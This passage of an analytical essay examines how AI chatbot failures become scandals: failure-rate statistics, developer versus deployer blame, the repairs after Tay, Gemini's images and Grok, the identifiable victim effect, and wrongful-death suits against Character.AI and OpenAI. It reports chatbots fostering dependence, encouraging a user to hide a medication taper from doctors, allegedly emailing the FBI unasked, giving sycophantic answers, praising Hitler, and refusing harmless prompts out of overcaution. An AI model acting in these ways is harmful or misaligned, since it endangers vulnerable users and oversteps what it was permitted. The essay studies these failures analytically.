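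Trends in coverage are also unreliable when the numbers are this small. If stories arise independently at an average of three a month, chance alone will produce six or more in about one month out of twelve. A reporter could then write about a wave of chatbot insults even though the chatbot had not changed.

In practice, stories are not independent, because one viral story leads more people to look for the same failure, which raises both the number of failures and the chance that someone posts them. Google says practically nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat before the screenshots went viral, and Dezendorf told Gizmodo that seeing other memes take off gave him the idea for ChipotlAI Max. Forgeries also create stories without any failure, which the model leaves out.

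Companies have the logs to work out the missing failure rate, but they seldom publish it when they apologise. In its statement about the message to the Michigan student, Google said only that language models "can sometimes" give nonsensical responses. It did give a figure for AI Overviews, reporting a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries for which an overview appeared. Because the figure counts unique queries, an answer that a million people saw may count once. It also covers only harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited content, so an overview can be wrong without being counted. Google said its tests found AI Overviews about as accurate as featured snippets, an older search feature, but gave no accuracy figure for either.

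Without a measured rate, people tend to assume one. Several experts CIO interviewed about hijacked customer-service bots discussed what would happen if freeloaders made up about 5% of a bot's traffic, a hypothetical figure. One calculated that a coding request costs around ten times as much as a question about an order. Another doubted that many people would bother, since they could use ChatGPT for free.

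### When a rare output matters

The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search* that he had heard of companies using the term "screenshot attacks" internally for bugs whose biggest risk is an embarrassing picture. Even if the failure rate is tiny, there are two good reasons not to put every viral output in this category.

One is severity. The total harm is the number of failures multiplied by the harm each one does, so rare failures can still do a lot of harm. In the invented example, one in 10 million came to 3,000 failures a month. Three thousand rude remarks are a nuisance, but if 3,000 people a month received the message that Gemini sent to the student in Michigan, some of them would probably already be suicidal.

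An investigator testing a claim of severe harm should look for evidence outside the chat. In September 2026, a Reddit user claimed that ChatGPT had used a linked Gmail account to write to the FBI without permission. The user later removed the post, and Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* could not verify the claim. The surviving screenshot shows a ChatGPT reply admitting that it had "crossed a serious line", but chatbots can generate confessions to things that never happened. The account's sent-mail folder would be much better evidence that the email existed, and the earlier chat would show whether the user had asked for it. If both supported the claim, a single case would justify an investigation, because an assistant that contacts the police unasked can do serious damage even if such contact is rare.

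The other reason is that a rare output may have a general cause. Hardly anybody asks how many rocks to eat. Google explained that almost no serious web page discusses the question, so the system relied on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. The same thing could happen with any question that only joke pages answer. Google therefore limited the use of satire and forum posts across many kinds of query, instead of correcting just this answer.

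An investigator can test for a general cause by using it to predict other failures. If satire is the cause, other absurd questions with mainly satirical answers should also produce bad overviews, and equally absurd questions with no satirical pages should not. For the threat attributed to Claude, an investigator could push just as hard for a "no". A model that says yes to one user and no to the other is probably giving in to whoever is asking, which is a form of sycophancy. If it keeps saying yes, the answer is more worrying. Reports from unconnected users can also point to a shared cause. In February 2026, several customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths found that its assistant, Olive, had started talking about its mother unprompted. According to CX Foundation, the likely source was a script people had written to make Olive more personable, and Woolworths removed it.

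It is reasonable to treat an output as noise if it disappears when the prompt is slightly reworded and would do little harm if it recurred. But showing that it is rare takes many attempts. After n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Repeating the KFC conversation 300 times without seeing the threat would therefore show, with that confidence, that Gemini makes it in fewer than about 1% of such conversations. Lowering that limit to one in 10 million would take 30 million repetitions, which is feasible for Google but not for a newspaper.

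## Does a clear culprit make a scandal, and does it bring a repair?

Google could run such a test because it built Gemini and operates it. The Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville had bought its chatbot from a supplier and could do little except switch it off. General Motors ended up commenting on a chatbot it had neither built nor installed. By definition, a scandal forces a named organisation to respond, but the public may well name one that cannot repair the fault.

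### The name in the chat window

The editors of the AI Incident Database try to record a developer and a deployer for each incident. The developer made all or part of the system, and the deployer is responsible for it in use. Google both developed and deployed Gemini. The dealer's chatbot had one deployer and at least two developers: Fullpath, which supplied it, and OpenAI, whose ChatGPT it ran on.

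Customers usually see only the deployer's brand. This simplifies the story, because readers can understand that a delivery company's chatbot insulted the company without knowing who supplied the software. It also hides the developer. Suppose fifty shops license the same language model, each under a different name, and the model tends to invent refund rules. If each shop gets two complaints a month, a local reporter may cover one of them as that shop's mistake, and nobody will notice that there were a hundred. If one famous chatbot had the same flaw, all hundred complaints would be about the same product, and a reporter could easily find the pattern.

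### "A remarkable submission"

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, to buy tickets at full price and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline did not allow. Air Canada refused him a refund. According to Business Law Today, the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had also linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, and said it had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, and won in February 2024.

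The case became famous for the airline's defence. According to the ruling, which Sookman (2024) quotes at length in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal wrote that "in effect" this made the chatbot a separate legal entity. The Conversation and many others report that Air Canada itself called the chatbot a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, but the phrase is the tribunal's reading of the argument. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on that website, whether on a static page or in a chat.

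Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* adds that the tribunal thought it unreasonable to expect visitors to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02.

The ruling makes attribution simple for the customer, because the deployer is responsible for the chatbot. It doesn't address the developer, and the tribunal apparently heard no evidence about who had designed the system. The case also doesn't fit the four properties well, because few people would have shared a screenshot of a plausible sentence about refunds, and the quotable line came from the legal dispute more than a year later.

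### Olive's mother

Woolworths' assistant Olive, which talked about its mother, shows how hard it can be to attribute a failure even when the deployer is obvious. A Woolworths spokesperson's comments to the *Australian Financial Review*, relayed by The Conversation, suggest that the script behind those remarks was several years old. When a customer typed something that looked like a date of birth, the system probably looked it up in an old decision tree, a fixed set of rules that match inputs to prepared replies, and returned a "fun fact". Olive also runs on a large language model, so customers took the remarks for the model's own. If Woolworths is right, Olive's most quoted lines were written by a person, without any involvement from the language model.

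Further testing found wrong prices for basic items, which The Conversation attributes to a different weakness. A language model has no access to today's prices unless someone connects it to a live database, and a poor connection can produce outdated ones. When The Conversation asked what a product cost, Olive checked whether it was in stock and explained the pickup fees.

Woolworths removed the script "as a result of customer feedback". The Conversation mentions no fix for the prices, although a wrong price can cost a shopper money and Australia's consumer regulator was already taking Woolworths to court over allegedly misleading discounts.

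A customer with a screenshot of Olive cannot tell whether a bad reply came from the script, the language model or the price data. Each may have a different owner and needs a different repair. The uncertainty also lets companies blame each other. When a hospital found that an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said customers could tailor the model themselves. When reporters accused *Sports Illustrated* of publishing AI-written articles under invented names, its publisher said it had licensed them from another company, which had assured it that humans wrote them.

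### Who responds when the culprit is known

Both excuses appear in *From Incidents to Insights*, in which Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied how companies and others react after an AI failure becomes public. They downloaded the AI Incident Database on 10 March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. For every incident, they noted whom it had harmed, whether the developer and the deployer were known, and whether the two were the same organisation. They then read 638 reports on the 48 incidents that the database's editors had tagged as having a response. Lastly, they sorted incidents into recurring types, such as Tesla crashes and deepfake scams, and compared those that drew a response with those that did not.

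The editors had started tagging responses in 2023, defining a response as an official public statement from an organisation or person allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system. They hoped companies would explain what had gone wrong, as software firms do after security breaches, so that other developers could avoid the same mistake.

Of the 163 reports with the tag, only five were official statements that the responsible party had volunteered. (The paper gives the total as 64 at one point, but 163 fits its claim that 97% of the tagged reports did not meet the definition, since five is 3% of 163 and 8% of 64.) The five include a blog post by Microsoft, a statement by Google, and a report on a security robot that had run into a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. Richards and colleagues judged that all five expressed an intention to improve, but none explained what the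 company had learnt or would do differently. The other tagged reports contained remarks that journalists or regulators had extracted from companies, or reactions from people who were not responsible, such as victims, campaigners and legislators.

The main finding concerns who was known to be responsible. The table gives the shares that Richards and colleagues report, and its last row and last column are calculated from those shares.

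| Developer and deployer | Share of all 962 incidents | Share of the 48 with a tagged response | Chance that an incident has a tagged response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, and the same organisation | 45% | 33% | about 4% |
| Both unknown | 9.4% | 29% | about 15% |
| All other incidents | about 46% | about 38% | about 4% |

Deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people) make up 80% of the incidents in which nobody is known to be responsible. Most were shared anonymously on social media. Some provoked strong reactions. After an advertisement used a fake Tom Hanks, the actor spoke publicly about legal protection for people's faces and voices. Fake nudes of pupils at a New Jersey high school led to promises of new laws. Richards and colleagues conclude that a known culprit does not make a response more likely and may make one less likely. They suggest that having nobody to hold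 responsible helped to mobilise people.

The evidence is weak for the second half of that conclusion, that a known culprit may make a response less likely. If responses had nothing to do with who was responsible, about 22 of the 48 incidents should have had one organisation as both developer and deployer. There were 16, and chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in ten. Fourteen incidents were anonymous where four or five would be expected, and that surplus is much too large to be chance. But none of those 14 can contain a statement from a responsible company, because no such company was known. The tag recorded public reactions in the anonymous cases and a mixture of public reactions and company statements in the rest, so the percentages are not comparable.

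The way incidents get into the database probably distorts the comparison too. Newspapers rarely cover an anonymous fake of an unknown adult that only a few acquaintances saw. The anonymous fakes they do cover tend to have something else that interests reporters, such as a famous victim or frightened parents at a school, and those features also provoke public reactions. A failure by Google or Tesla can get into the database just because the company is well known. Recorded incidents with known culprits could therefore draw weaker reactions than those without, even if naming a culprit makes reactions stronger across all failures.

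Three incidents had far more tagged reports than any others. Reporters could name a company responsible in two of them, *Sports Illustrated*'s invented authors and Gemini's historical images, but not in the third, the New Jersey case. An uproar can evidently happen with or without a clear culprit. The study better supports the more modest conclusion that companies rarely explain themselves just because everybody knows they are responsible.

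Some of the study's smaller comparisons are relevant to whether the deployer hides the developer. Richards and colleagues found no case of a large technology company responding when another business deployed its language model and caused harm. (Their appendix lists a blog post about Bing Chat, whose developer and deployer they count as different organisations, but the post came from the deployer.) They found only one response when governments deployed a system that harmed the public, and it was about changes to the Detroit police's use of facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Microsoft published a blog post after harming users, but when it harmed an organisation, it opened an inquiry within a month. That contrast rests on only two incidents, which involved different kinds of harm.

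Repetition can also change whom people blame. People usually blame the driver when a partly automated car crashes. But when Teslas on Autopilot kept hitting parked emergency vehicles, journalists blamed the company, pointing out in one article that this was the third such crash. Several similar crashes look like a fault in the car rather than one driver's carelessness.

Richards and colleagues acknowledge that their database consists almost entirely of English-language media reports, which favour surprising and controversial events. A handful of people submitted hundreds of reports each, and one described leaving an incident when new articles added nothing or time ran out. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of public attention. Richards and colleagues make no claims about AI failures in general, and their percentages describe only the database.

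### What was repaired after four scandals

A company can repair a failure more or less thoroughly. It can remove the offending output, change a product setting (such as the instructions, the filters or who may use it), or correct whatever made the system produce such outputs. In each of the four cases below, one company both developed and deployed the system, so it was free to correct the cause.

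| Scandal | Output | Product setting | Underlying cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Ended with the chatbot | None that lasted | Microsoft gave up the product |
| Gemini's historical images, February 2024 | Google switched off images of people | Paying subscribers first on relaunch | New image model and new tests |
| Grok's praise of Hitler, July 2025 | xAI paused replies and began deleting posts | xAI removed old instructions and published the new ones | Disputed inside the company |
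| Grok's undressed images, January 2026 | The public flood stopped | Limits on editing photos, blocks in some countries | Grok could still make them in February |

Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets within 24 hours of its launch on Twitter. In the company's blog post, a vice president named Lee explained that Microsoft had first tried Tay in user studies and that Twitter was then the "logical place" to reach a massive group of users. Richards and colleagues object to the word "logical". They argue that most people accept that developers should test a product on gradually larger groups, but that going straight to a massive one is contentious. Microsoft tried several times to fix Tay before shutting it down for good, according to *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people and companies respond to AI harm. The shutdown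 ended Tay's tweets but did not protect users of the same platform from a similar failure by another company nine years later.

Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people three weeks after the feature launched. Users had received, among other things, pictures of racially diverse Nazis. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, which makes sense for a request such as "someone walking a dog", but had not allowed for requests where a range is plainly wrong. Raghavan added that the model had also become too cautious over time and had started to refuse harmless prompts.

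This is much more than Richards and colleagues give Google credit for. They discuss a shorter statement on X, which admitted inaccuracies but contained no apology, whereas Raghavan apologised and named two causes. In a memo to staff that NPR (2024) reviewed, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised structural changes, better launch procedures and more testing. Google restored images of people about six months later with a new image model, Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. TechCentral.ie's *Google updates AI image generation tools after ‘inaccuracy’ incident* (2024) reports that only paying subscribers could use the restored feature at first.

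Of the four repairs, this one went deepest, at least by Google's account. An outsider could test whether Google had fixed the underlying judgement or only its pictures of Nazis by asking for images of ordinary street scenes and of historical groups that had not featured in the scandal. Raghavan did not promise that embarrassing results would never recur.

**Grok**, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on X (formerly Twitter). On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced the behaviour to the system prompt, the instructions that guide a chatbot's replies. An update the weekend before had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line on the day of the posts.

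Within days, Musk and xAI had given three explanations. On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which puts some of the blame on users. According to xAI's official account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* summarises, an update late on 7 July accidentally restored old instructions that made Grok imitate the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours. In the apology, which iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes, xAI said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". But in a post on 12 July, which Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* reproduces, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt and that there was "too much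 garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He said the next foundation model should be much better.

Both explanations could be true, since bad instructions may have set off a tendency that the model had picked up in training. But they call for different repairs, and xAI's quick repair dealt only with the instructions. The company deleted the old ones, reorganised the code and published the new system prompt. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, that prompt instructs Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to assume that the media and X are biased. If Musk was right about the foundation model, its "knowledge and values" were what needed repair. One could separate the two causes by giving the old instructions to a different company's model. If that model also praised Hitler, the instructions would be mostly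 to blame.

xAI's remark about the language model resembles one of Raghavan's, that the Gemini app is separate from Google Search and from the company's underlying AI models. Both may be accurate. Both also confine the blame to one replaceable part and protect the products that the company most needs people to trust.

In the next Grok scandal, around New Year 2026, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported on 2 January that some of the images showed minors and that the French government considered the content "clearly illegal". At the peak, people were using Grok this way thousands of times an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

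After an initial limit on image generation, X announced stronger measures on 14 January. It said the Grok account could no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that it would block users from generating such images where they are illegal. Channels TV's *Musk's Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash* (2026) reports that California's attorney general had opened an investigation by then, and that several countries had started their own or blocked Grok.

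Nine reporters then tested the new limits. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February, found that Grok still made such pictures for them, even when they told it that the people shown did not consent. But X had largely repaired Grok's public account, which no longer produced "the same flood" of images, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

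The January scandal involved the same kind of harm as the anonymous deepfakes in Richards and colleagues' study. When nobody knows who made a fake nude or with what software, victims have to ask for new laws, which take years. With Grok, governments knew which company to threaten, and the company changed the product within two weeks of France's complaint. The cases differ in other ways, above all in scale, but this is some evidence that a clear culprit speeds up a response, even if it does not make the response thorough.

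### Do companies fix only what people photographed?

Critics say that a company in a scandal blocks the outputs people shared and leaves the underlying fault. Most of the harm to the company comes from those outputs, so the easiest adequate repair is to stop people from getting more of them. A filter on a few phrases may do that without changing the model's tendency to produce them. Olive's references to its mother were removed while its prices went unmentioned, and Yuanbao produced an obscenity within two months of Tencent's first apology.

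Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger set of 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, another public catalogue compiled mainly from news reports. They had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, read each incident's summary and linked articles and record what people had done about it.

| Action after the incident | Share of 1,060 incidents |
|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 51% |
| Investigation | 34% |
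| Lawsuit | 17% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 11% |
| Change to the system's design | 11% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| Permanent end of a product or feature | 4% |

AI companies made statements in 489 incidents and changed a system's design in 109. Xiao and colleagues also report that 28% of incidents led to some kind of reform. That total appears to include content removal, because design changes, discontinued products and new laws or policies add up to only 22%. Removing content is hardly a reform, so 22% is the fairer figure.

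These numbers have weaknesses. The language model was right about 87% of the time on a sample that people had also coded, which leaves a wide margin of error for actions as rare as design changes. A catalogue of news reports will also miss most of the repairs that companies make without announcing them. Public outcry occurred in 9% of the incidents, but Xiao and colleagues do not report whether design changes were more common in that group, so the figures can't show whether scandal makes repairs more likely.

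The main argument for scandal is that it gets a fast response. DPD disabled its chatbot immediately, xAI paused Grok's replies within a day, and Google suspended a major new feature three weeks after launch. Moffatt, by contrast, needed a tribunal and more than a year to get $812.02. Richards and colleagues found that large technology companies engaged seriously with harms to users that a regulator had authority over, and superficially or not at all with other harms. Where no regulator has authority, embarrassment may be the only pressure available. Even a regulator with authority may need a scandal to draw its attention to a problem, as the investigations of Grok suggest.

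A shallow repair isn't always bad. Much of the harm from Grok's pictures came from the victims' acquaintances and strangers seeing them in public, so stopping the public display helped people at once, whatever the model could still do in private. It is less clear that deleting Grok's posts praising Hitler was enough, because they may have come from something in the model that could also have less obvious effects, such as slanted answers about history. When a failure is alignment-relevant, the embarrassing output is often the best clue to a wider tendency, and a patch that hides the output makes the tendency harder to find.

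Hasty repairs can also cause new failures. Google had tuned Gemini's image feature partly to avoid what Raghavan called the "traps" of earlier image generators, and Richards and colleagues suggest that its images of racially diverse Nazis may have come from overcorrecting for biased outputs. In July 2025, Musk complained that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both left-wing clichés and "MechaHitler". A developer who adjusts a model after each embarrassment, without measuring how it behaves on ordinary requests, can easily cause the opposite scandal.

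After a scandal, companies may be more likely to correct the cause when they need the faulty feature back and know that people will test it again on the day it returns. Google rebuilt its image generator. It wanted to offer pictures of people again, and it could not do that with the feature switched off or with a filter that refused every historical request. Microsoft, by contrast, could abandon Tay, and Woolworths lost nothing by deleting an old joke about Olive's mother. These four or five cases are too few to establish a rule.

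## How much does a named victim change?

Olive mildly annoyed its customers, and Air Canada's passenger lost a few hundred dollars. People have died after other AI failures, and newspapers tell those stories through one named person, giving an age and a photograph and usually quoting a parent. The usual explanation is that people care more about one victim they can picture than about many they can't, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. The effect looked well established for years, but the evidence for it has become much weaker.

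### A girl called Rokia

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1968 that the death of a particular person arouses feelings that a "statistical death" does not. The standard example is Jessica McClure, a toddler who fell into a well in Texas in 1987. The public sent more than $700,000 for her rescue, which could have saved many other children if spent on preventive health care. But people may have responded to her age, her face or the drama of the rescue. To test whether identification matters by itself, an experimenter has to identify a victim without telling donors anything about her.

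*Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) reports two experiments in which people gave more when the recipient had already been chosen, even though they weren't told who it was. In the first, students began with $10 each, and half of them then drew a card that made them lose it. Those who had kept their money could give some to one of the losers, whom they knew only by a number. They gave $3.42 on average if they drew the number just before deciding how much to give, and $2.12 if they drew it just after. In the second, 234 people in Pittsburgh who had earned $5 for filling in a survey could donate some of it towards a house for a poor family. They gave $2.93 on average if the charity had already chosen the family and $2.33 if it had yet to choose.

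Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, asked 247 students in Jerusalem how much they would give towards an expensive drug for either one dying child or eight. Students pledged an average of 83.90 shekels to a single child when they were given the child's age, name and photograph, and 47.17 when they were told nothing about the child. For the group of eight, the same details made no difference (43.48 and 44.11). In a later experiment with real money, 78 students gave an average of 6.37 shekels to one identified child and 3.22 to eight identified children. This suggests a preference for helping one victim over several, but the experiment had no unidentified child for comparison, so it doesn't show whether identifying a victim increases donations.

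The best-known version is in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). People on a university campus in Pennsylvania, again with $5 they had just earned, read one of two letters from the charity Save the Children. One had a picture and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. The other gave figures on the millions of people short of food in several African countries. People who read the letter about Rokia gave an average of $2.83, and those who read the figures gave $1.17.

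Small and colleagues then tried to make donors more consistent by explaining the effect to them beforehand. Gifts to Rokia fell to $1.36, and gifts in response to the figures hardly changed. In another experiment, Rokia's story raised $2.38 alone but only $1.43 when the letter also included the figures. If newspaper readers behaved like these donors, adding the number of similar cases to one family's story would make them care less.

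### The effect shrinks

Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, pooled 41 results and found an average correlation of r = 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help people offered. If giving follows a bell curve, a person shown an identified victim would give more than a person not shown one about 53% of the time. The effect was reliable mainly for single victims and for appeals with features such as a photograph of a poor child who was hardly to blame for the situation. Unlike Rokia, most people harmed by software do not fit that description.

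Even the 0.05 estimate was probably too high. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) notes that one of the pooled studies, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of only 0.004. It also cites a reanalysis that found moderate evidence of publication bias and an average correlation of 0.002 after correcting for it.

The reanalysis came from Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, who also ran a new version of the Rokia study and registered their plans in advance. An online atlas of replications lists it as a failed replication of *Sympathy and callousness*. The effect size was a partial eta squared of .000, with a 95% confidence interval from .000 to .003. This means that identification accounted for no more than about 0.3% of the variation in donations, once the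 other factors in the experiment are set aside.

Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's second experiment, also with a registered plan. They analysed responses from 1,835 of the 2,003 Americans who completed it online. About half of those 1,835 were in the four conditions that matched the original.

| Average amount people said they would give | One child, identified | One child, unidentified | Eight children, identified | Eight children, unidentified |
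|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kogut and Ritov, 112 students (shekels) | 52.9 | 36.1 | 29.9 | 45.4 |
| Majumder and colleagues, 930 of the participants (dollars, maximum 5) | 2.75 | 2.85 | 2.72 | 2.70 |

The researchers in the replication distorted the photographs to protect the children. In Kogut and Ritov's first experiment, identifying the victim made a significant difference only when it included a picture, so blurring the faces may have removed what produced the effect. This weakness matters here because newspapers usually print the photograph unblurred.

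*Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people, suggests that larger groups of victims receive less help. That would be a reason for reporters to write about one person at a time, but not a reason to think the person's name matters.

### Donors are not readers

Everyone in these experiments read the appeal, usually because a researcher had paid them for another task and then handed them the appeal. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a name makes people stop and read, which is what an editor wants to know. As with vivid messages, a name could have a large effect on attention even if it has none on generosity.

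Research on news is more directly relevant. Communication scholars compare the influence of an exemplar, a single case that illustrates a wider issue, with that of the base rate, the figure for how common something is. In experiments that the German researchers Hans-Bernd Brosius and Anke Bathelt published in 1994, people heard radio reports that stated how many people held some opinion and included a few interviews. When the interviews did not match the stated figure, listeners' ideas of what most people thought followed the interviews more than the figure. By analogy, three articles about deaths after long conversations with a chatbot could give readers a firm impression of how often such deaths happen, even if the articles gave accurate numbers.

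A story about a named victim does not always lead readers to blame the company. In the 1980s, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar showed American viewers television reports on poverty. Those who saw a report about one poor person were more likely to hold poor people responsible for their own poverty than those who saw poverty presented as a national trend. A story about one teenager may similarly lead readers to look for what the teenager or the parents did wrong.

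None of this work measured which stories people choose. A direct test would be easy for any large news site. It could run the same article under a headline that names one victim and a headline that gives the number of victims, then count the clicks on each, as Upworthy did when it tested its headlines.

### What comes with the name

Named victims may be prominent in the news because their cases are easier to report, rather than because readers sympathize with them. A named victim usually has relatives who can be interviewed and who own photographs of the victim. The relatives may also have the victim's phone, with the whole conversation with the AI saved on it. If they sue, their complaint sets out the events in order, with quotations and dates. American law generally protects journalists who accurately report what a court filing alleges, so a lawsuit makes an article about a large company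 much safer to publish.

On this account, reporters write about named victims because material about them is available. A family can supply a lot of it, as in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026), which is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. It opens with a painting he made and the message on the back of the canvas. His father gave an interview, and the family provided the pictures. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that two specialist legal organisations are supporting his parents, who have set up a foundation in his name.

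Under both explanations, named victims should get coverage, but the timing should differ. If sympathy is enough, the story should break when people learn of the death. If reporters need the material, it should break when the family releases the chats or files the suit. The next three cases are the best known in which relatives have blamed a chatbot for a death.

### Setzer, Raine and Wan

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Character.AI's users chat with bots that play invented characters. Garcia alleged that her son had become dependent on one that played a *Game of Thrones* character, and that the product was unsafe for children. The *New York Times* published a long article about him the same week.

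Character.AI said it was heartbroken and announced new safety features, but contested the claims in court and argued that its chatbots' output was protected speech. A federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed in May 2025. In November 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its bots, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. A California law that Garcia had campaigned for also took effect that month. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

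Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. The Shortcut's *OpenAI is being sued for wrongful death* reports that his parents searched his phone for an explanation, expecting to find it in text messages or social media, and instead found months of conversations with ChatGPT. They sued OpenAI in August. The Shortcut calls this the first known wrongful death suit involving an AI company, but Garcia had sued ten months earlier.

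*Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) summarises the parents' allegations that ChatGPT made Adam psychologically dependent, discouraged him from confiding in his family, and gave him information and encouragement that contributed to his death. The complaint quotes ChatGPT as writing, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." The parents also allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. If so, the conversations continued after the company's software had detected the danger.

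OpenAI said it was deeply saddened and that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges but could become less reliable in long ones, where parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". This was an unusually specific admission of a general weakness, not just of one bad conversation. Within about five weeks the company had introduced parental controls. But in November 2025 it denied in court that it had caused the death, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than a hundred times. His parents acknowledge that ChatGPT sometimes did, according to The Shortcut.

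Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had epilepsy and died in February 2026 after coming off her medication. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026) reports that Wan had been told she would lose her job and worried that the drug was affecting her speech in interviews. Her parents allege that ChatGPT planned the withdrawal, at times encouraged her to hide it from her doctors, and reassured her about seizure-like symptoms. Her neurologist told the *New York Times* that he would not have considered taking her off the drug.

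The parents' lawyers cite OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for how its models should behave. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on regulated medical advice has lower authority. The lawyers say this proves OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and chose to build one for copyright but not for medical advice. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that it involved an older model and that newer ones are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help. No court has ruled on the claims.

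OpenAI withdrew that model, GPT-4o, from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after Wan is thought to have died and eight months before her parents sued. Their lawsuit therefore cannot have prompted the withdrawal, and it has not clearly led to any product change so far.

### Why the news came late

| | Age | Died | Family sued | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer | 14 | February 2024 | October 2024 | 8 months |
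| Adam Raine | 16 | April 2025 | August 2025 | 4 months |
| Bowen Wan | 31 | February 2026 | October 2026 | 8 months |
| Mathias Habib | 15 | April 2026 | October 2026 | 6 months |

All four were identifiable victims with grieving parents from the day they died, but wide coverage of the chatbot's part in their deaths seems to have begun with the lawsuits. This favours the rival explanation only moderately, because nobody outside the family could have known about the chats earlier, and lawyers often advise clients to say nothing until they file. The table also leaves out every family that never sued.

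At least one family got coverage without a lawsuit. In August 2025, eight days before the Raines filed suit, the *New York Times* published an essay by Laura Reiley about her daughter Sophie, who had confided in ChatGPT before her suicide. Reiley is a journalist, so she could write the account herself, without the lawyer and reporter most families need.

Lawsuits are even more useful in these cases because the conversations are long. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* (2026) reports that the *New York Times* reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT and counted at least 158 times when she expressed concern about reducing her dose. A screenshot can't show a pattern like that, so somebody has to read the whole log, count, and pick out the worst lines. Few people would do that for a stranger who was unharmed. Lawyers and reporters did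 most of the work of finding the quotable outputs and self-contained excerpts in these stories, and they did it because there was a victim.

Relatives also provide quotations that would make better headlines than most of what the chatbots wrote. Maria Raine said, "ChatGPT killed my son." Wan's mother told the *New York Times* that it was as if her daughter had been "under a spell". Soha Habib said that ChatGPT "had twenty-three days to warn a mother".

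One side selected this material, which is its main weakness. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a law blog, warns that the motion to combine a group of suits against OpenAI is a partisan document, and the same is true of any complaint. Readers who see ten terrible replies out of 270,000 messages do not know what the others were like. But the whole log exists, and an opposing lawyer will eventually read it and be able to challenge the selection, which is not true of most viral screenshots.

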